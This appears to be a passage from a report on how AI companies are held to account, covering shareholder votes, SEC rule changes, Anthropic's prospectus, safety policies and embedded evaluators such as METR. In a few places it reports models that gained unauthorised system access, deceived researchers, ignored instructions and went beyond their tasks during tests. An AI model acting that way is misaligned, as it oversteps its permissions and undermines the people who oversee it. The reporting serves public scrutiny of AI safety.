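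The company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as interference with its ordinary business or poor results in earlier votes. It can usually exclude one that orders the directors to act, because state law puts the board in charge of running the company. Proponents therefore write "shareholders request", and the SEC has historically accepted such nonbinding proposals as proper under state law, according to Mondaq's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*. Directors can ignore even a majority vote in favour. At most companies that would be unwise, since the same shareholders elect them, but directors are much less likely to lose their seats over it if a founder controls the election.

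### Removing the founders' votes

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, proposed a yearly report on Alphabet's use of other people's data to develop AI. The report would assess the risks to the company and to "public welfare", according to the text in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's board replied that its existing rules provided enough oversight. The proposal won 12.2% of the vote.

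Larry Page, Sergey Brin and a few others hold Class B shares with ten votes each. Alphabet does not publish results by class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial-data provider, estimates how everybody else voted:

1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, of which 1,511 million were in favour, 10,807 million were against and the rest were abstentions.
2. The 836 million Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes. The estimate assumes that their owners cast all of these against the proposal, as the board recommended.
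3. Without them, 4,012 million votes remain, and the 1,511 million in favour are 38% of that.

The assumption in the second step may be too strong, because some Class B holders may not have voted or may have disagreed with the board. Removing only Page and Brin's votes, 52.7% of all votes outstanding, puts support at 31%. Outside support was probably about a third, nearly three times the official figure, but the proposal would still have lost.

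When the founders' votes are excluded in the same way, support for a proposal to end their extra votes rises from the official 31.1% to between 79% and 96%. Alphabet's outside shareholders are clearly willing to defy the board, but most of them did not support the AI report.

Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. A company may leave a proposal off the ballot if it won less than 5% at its first vote and is filed again soon afterwards. A Canadian church pension fund proposed that Alphabet write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter. The proposal officially won 3.7% of the vote, but about 11.5% excluding Class B shares.

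Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the general votes, so an advisory proposal they oppose will fail even if every other shareholder supports it.

### What shareholders asked for, and what they got

Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, gives results for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The Meta figures that exclude its founder's votes are minimums, because they assume that everyone voted and that all of the founder's 60.8% of the votes went against the proposal. If turnout was lower, outside support was higher. Amazon and Microsoft have no shares with extra votes.

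| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Official support | Estimate without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | Over 40%, if turnout was like 2026's |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on data used to develop AI | 12.2% | 31–38% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | About 29% |
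| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | About 12% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | About 5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data used to develop AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate goals | 6.9% | At least 18% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate goals | 18.4% | Not needed |
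| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Over 26% | Not needed |

The climate report proposal won a much larger share of the vote at Amazon than at Meta, mostly or entirely because of the votes held by Meta's founder. Alphabet's version won about 7% officially and 23% excluding Class B shares, so outside investors at the three companies probably hold similar views.

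Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. In all three years, proponents raised dangers to society, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Little of the latest fall came from shareholders changing their minds. Support for the data report was 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta in 2025, and almost the same in 2026. But the number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026, and some of the new ones lowered the average because they had hardly any support. At Amazon, a proposal for a workers' council to advise on AI received 0.001% of the vote. The larger drop between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain.

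The companies conceded very little. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that Alphabet defeated three AI proposals in 2025, and its board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026. Alphabet did create a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and then cited it as a reason to vote against the audit-committee proposal. Nothing shows that Alphabet created the committee because of the proposal, and doing so required almost nothing of the company. At Amazon, the climate proposal won 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and returned in 2026, presumably because its proponents had not received the report they wanted.

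Microsoft's shareholders were due to vote again on 8 December 2026. The campaign, led by a Catholic order of nuns, concerns customers such as armies. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proponents put their combined holdings at more than $300 million, almost four times the previous year's total. One proponent adds that 56% of outside investors in Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, supported a human-rights assessment. The figure is the proponents' own, but it suggests that a specific complaint about how customers use a product can win over a majority of outside investors.

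These proposals asked for reports, committees and studies, and none would have delayed a model. Investors may have rejected some of them because another report seemed pointless. The votes are therefore weak evidence about what shareholders would do if they had to choose between safety and profit, the choice Hart and Zingales had in mind.

### The SEC withdraws

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, which said the staff would not recommend punishing the company for leaving the proposal out. These letters did not bind anyone, but DLA Piper's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance announces significant change* (2025) notes that companies and proponents seldom went to court. In practice, the staff settled most disputes at less expense than a lawsuit.

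On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion and their reasons at least 80 days ahead, according to BCLP's *SEC completes its exit from 14a-8 shareholder proposal debates* (2026). A company that declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion could get a "no objection" letter without the staff examining its reasoning. Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner, protested that the staff had orders to "rubber stamp those submissions irrespective of their content", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC staff reviews of requests to exclude shareholder proposals*. In December, an executive order directed the SEC to review its rules on shareholder proposals, according to *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review* (Farkas, Rosner and colleagues, 2026).

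The staff kept one exception, for disputes over whether a proposal was proper under state law, until 14 August 2026. They then stopped responding altogether and ended the "no objection" letters. But the underlying rule had not changed (Grannis, Mainoo and Ho 2026, *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*), so a company that excluded a proposal without good grounds could still lose in court.

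Amazon's ballot is the best indication of the effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with it on five, proponents withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. At the previous year's rate, two or three would have. Alphabet and Meta, whose founders could defeat any proposal anyway, made little use of their new freedom. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice, as it had the year before, and Meta filed none.

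When no neutral party reviews a company's decision to exclude a shareholder proposal, a proponent who thinks the exclusion is wrong has to sue. A pension fund can afford a lawsuit that someone with $2,000 of stock cannot. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* describes more litigation in the 2026 season.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, leaving shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own documents. It argued that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave it, and that many of the original reasons for the rule have not held up in practice. Critics can also point to Alphabet's 2026 ballot, where two proposals from conservative groups took up space on every shareholder's ballot and won about 0.2% of the vote each. But if company documents determine who may file a proposal, founder-controlled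 boards will have a large say in what those documents require.

The SEC also wants to end "notices of exempt solicitation", which investors use to publish their case to fellow shareholders. The campaigners at Microsoft published their statement in one. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, but the commitment covers only one company and lasts only through 2027.

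### What securities law makes a company reveal

A company selling shares to the public must describe the material risks of buying them. Broadly, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test concerns the investor's money, so it may not cover a danger to the public.

In the invented three-month example, securities law covers the $4 billion of expected harm to the developer but not the $16 billion to everyone else. The $4 billion is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's value, and lawyers for a company of that size could argue that it is too small to require disclosure.

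The SEC does not decide whether a company is too dangerous to sell shares. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy. The sale went ahead despite calls for more scrutiny, which Direct Message News recounts in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that the risks deserved greater scrutiny before the sale, and David Sacks, a prominent investor and ally of President Trump, had called for a pause while someone investigated a departing researcher's warnings.

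### Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The section includes facts that matter to people who will never own the stock. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator powers, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

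Most of the section, however, presents harm to the public as a risk to the business. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes a warning that the models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. Anthropic lists safety incidents, action by regulators and damage to its reputation as the consequences. Nolan reports that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Such an accident could leave shareholders with an uninsured loss and victims with nobody able to compensate them.

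Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects to this one-sidedness. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. He finds that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. He is right that it does not estimate the harm Anthropic's own products might do to other people. However, some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic, such as a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged someone in the Netherlands, and no prospectus could cover every harm from AI.

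Some readers found the warnings extreme, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning the risk to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic does write that "concerns have been raised", including inside the company, without saying whether it shares them.

The best argument for relying on a prospectus is that investors who buy shares on the strength of a materially false one can sue for their losses, whereas a misleading blog post about safety may have no legal consequences. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to disclose embarrassing incidents. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing privacy failures as a possibility when, they alleged, its managers already knew of a flaw in the social network Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

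Liability works less well for forecasts. A warning that something "could" happen is almost impossible to prove false, and it helps the company defend itself if the event occurs. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add warnings, so the 69,800 words may be due as much to caution about lawsuits as to openness about AI.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms its products cause to others. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically to shareholders on its public purpose, so this would be a modest step. Enforcement would be harder. Investors can sue over a false prospectus because they can show what they paid and what they lost. A company would have the same reason to be careful with a statement to the public only if somebody had a comparable right to sue over it.

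## Safety promises and what companies did when keeping them was costly

AI companies make many public promises about safety, but most give nobody a right to sue. A company that makes a voluntary commitment chooses the wording, judges its own compliance, and can usually withdraw the promise. A contract is an agreement that another party can enforce in court. A legal duty comes from a statute or a court ruling and applies whether or not the company agreed to it.

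Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for three months and then releases one after a month. If the promise was only on its website, the developer may face criticism and lose some staff. If it was in a contract with a hospital, the hospital can claim damages or end the contract, though it can also waive the clause in return for a discount. If a statute required the tests, a regulator could fine the developer, and the hospital could not waive the requirement.

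Some safety promises are partly voluntary and partly required by law. California, for instance, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers still decide most of its contents.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards must come before a developer trains or releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has the usual parts of such a framework.

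Anthropic first defines thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Its staff then look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Since 2024 the company has not committed to tests chosen in advance, because it found that the most accurate tests changed too often. Staff therefore decide by making an argument from the evidence rather than by checking a model against a fixed score.

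Models that cross the threshold need safeguards. For weapons, these include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on which users may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve it.

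The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board has to approve any changes, but it only has to consult the trust. Anthropic lists four further versions by 8 July 2026. The last two took effect while the trust did not have its board majority.

Anthropic must publish each new version of its safety policy and record what changed, which at least lets outsiders notice when it weakens a promise. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

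### What the scorecards measured

Researchers have graded companies on several sets of promises, though the grades are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company against a rubric, using only public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored at least 60%.

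Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. They may have neglected security or sensibly kept the details secret. The study attributes some of the uncertainty to vague wording in the commitments and to the White House's failure to create a way to monitor what companies did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, many of them from the earlier group, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later graded twelve of the resulting frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Because SaferAI graded only the documents, a company could score well with a thorough policy that it ignored.

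The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade it awarded. These grades predate the events of 2026, and most of the steps that earn credit, such as publishing a policy or a test result, require little sacrifice from a company. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers only its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

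### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say so publicly. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The new one separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

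It still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
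| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

The last row does not appear in the policy, but it follows from the others. It also describes when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Under the new policy, Anthropic therefore promises to delay mainly when it would lose relatively little by doing so.

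Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

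Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, and that an honest, limited promise is better than a grand one it would break under pressure.

That is a reasonable defence of the new wording but a poor one of the old. Ulysses expected to want to change course later, so he had himself tied to the mast and ordered his crew not to untie him. Anthropic, by contrast, could release itself from its promise. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which pausing would leave the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the old promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it when doing so required a large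 sacrifice.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Both leading companies have held back models in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It gave up sales to everyone else until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

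Losing two months of sales was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic also had some commercial reasons to restrict the release. A wave of break-ins carried out with Claude would have been disastrous for the company. The restricted release also advertised the model's power and saved computing capacity, which Anthropic was buying at short notice later that year. None of the four thresholds in the February policy concerned hacking as such, so the decision is better evidence of the judgement of Anthropic's managers than of the framework's strength.

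OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement in working without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

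Customers would not want an assistant like that, so OpenAI might have withdrawn it for purely commercial reasons. The company had also launched three other models that month, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the withdrawal probably set OpenAI back only a few weeks. Still, OpenAI abandoned a launch date because of test results, which nobody seemed willing to do with GPT-4o in 2024. This case is therefore better evidence than the GPT-4o launch that safety tests can change a decision.

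Between these episodes, both companies paused some training after their AI agents had attacked or entered other people's systems. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company gave up new features and some speed, but it did so after a visible failure, when carrying on as before would also have hurt it.

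### The AI-research threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company's working definition is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The fear is that other dangers would then arrive sooner, perhaps before safeguards were ready.

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

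The original policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. The February version instead calls for a list of plans, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or can trust its rivals' safeguards.

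Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. He described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after already moving dozens. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

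Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The immediate disadvantage to Anthropic was smaller, because it had released its latest models three weeks before and had just raised a great deal of money. The company also faced public criticism, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

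*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, so the rise doesn't establish that they reward caution. At most, it suggests that shareholders will tolerate a delay of this length. Extending the delay in January while a rival released something better would be a stronger test.

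### Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic has argued for most of 2026 that the industry may need to slow down together. In June it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued in a report published the day before that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

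The argument against acting alone is a version of the race model, and Anthropic relied on this argument when it changed its policy in February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are too great to give up. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down.

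Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences its rivals weakens the case against being the first developer to delay a model. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If this works for safety practices in general, it might also work for delays. A developer that holds back a finished model also gives governments unusually credible evidence that it believes its own warnings. But a delay costs a rival far more to copy than a new testing method does, and the rival may try to win the developer's customers instead.

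The six-week delay shows that companies have options between racing and stopping. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow development on its own, but the company then did so briefly. A leading company with money in hand can apparently delay for weeks, but it is unclear whether it could delay for a year. The argument for rules covering everyone is strongest for these longer delays.

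Amodei proposes a federal law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including during training.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would have powers to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training.

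He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period voluntarily.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies that lobbied for them. The objection has some merit for audits and risk assessments, which a company worth $1.3 trillion can afford more easily than a new competitor can. It has less merit for the waiting period, which would delay whoever had the strongest model and give followers time to catch up. Anthropic does stand to gain in one respect, because if it intends to slow down anyway, a law would make its rivals slow down too. But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would ask for the same law, so Anthropic's interest in the proposal doesn't settle whether it is good.

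### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements to regulation, a preference the vice president praised at the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised internal safety controls, teams to monitor those controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" but voluntary.

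The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
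| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The board meeting is only an aim, and at Meta and SpaceX a founder controls the election of the directors who would sit on the committee.

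The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, can ask companies to explain themselves, which makes it something like the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, although it may lose favour with a government that buys its products. The accord also leaves room for later legislation. That possibility may be the best reason for companies that would rather regulate themselves to meet the deadlines.

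## Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and employee protest

Anyone who wants to hold an AI company to account has to rely on information that the company controls. Suppose the invented developer announces that it tested a model for three months, when it stopped after one. The test records are on its own computers, and the people who know the truth work for it. Its trustees would hear about the tests from managers, and investors would read about them in documents that managers approved. A court can order the company to hand over its records, but only once somebody has found enough evidence to bring a case.

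Four kinds of people could reveal the truth about an AI company. An invited evaluator examines the company under an agreement it has signed. An auditor required by law has a right to see the company's records with or without its consent. A whistleblower learns of a danger or wrongdoing at work and reports it without permission. An employee who protests openly may reveal no secrets, and relies on the company's need for her work to give her influence.

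| | How she might learn about the missing two months | What might stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | She asks for the test records and the developer agrees | The developer refuses, or removes the evidence from her report |
| Auditor required by law | She demands the records | The developer hides them and risks a penalty |
| Whistleblower | She ran the tests, or works with someone who did | Fear of dismissal, a lawsuit or losing her shares |
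| Open protester | Her colleagues are already complaining about the launch date | Dismissal, or too few colleagues joining her |

The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord are closer to invited evaluators, because no statute guarantees them access.

### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was starting with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can make METR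 remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

Anthropic wants evaluators to neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it for money. METR accepted no payment for the reviews it published in November, although Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

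Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is more commercial. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

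### What METR found in November

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

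In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and held about fifteen interviews. Using a score that combines many benchmarks, they found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR settled on about 2 but would not have been surprised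 by 1.3 or 3.

The range is wide enough that Anthropic's August statement may have been correct. METR's finding that Anthropic understated the acceleration mainly concerns the difference in confidence between the public and private versions. An outsider with only the public version could not have noticed this difference, so METR's access was useful.

Readers cannot properly check METR's estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and explain which conclusions depended on them. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

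Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. His reason is plausible, since any rival would value a method that doubles the speed of research. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Redaction had mattered less in an earlier exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from any exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions.

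Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, before the November reviews, that outsiders need to see evidence as well as verdicts. An accountant's signature is useful because accountants largely agree on how to check a set of books. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so two competent evaluators could study the same data and disagree.

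The October terms may make little difference, although they sound stricter than the right Anthropic used in November because they limit redactions to predefined categories. Anthropic counts information about computing and training as sensitive, and much of the evidence about the speed of its research is probably information of that kind.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards that apply to accountants. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

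METR has criticised Anthropic in public both before and since then. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report. The evaluators' friendships evidently don't stop them from publishing unwelcome findings, though the friendships may affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

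The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything. Five days after METR published its November reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, and at the end of the month it delayed its next model. METR's findings may have influenced both decisions, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and no evidence has been published that establishes Anthropic would have acted differently without METR.

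### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes much of what each agreed to do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
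|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Sets its own priorities within that run |
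| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. The nonprofit Transluce, one of the assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

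Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and, under its terms, ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because outsiders know least about those models.

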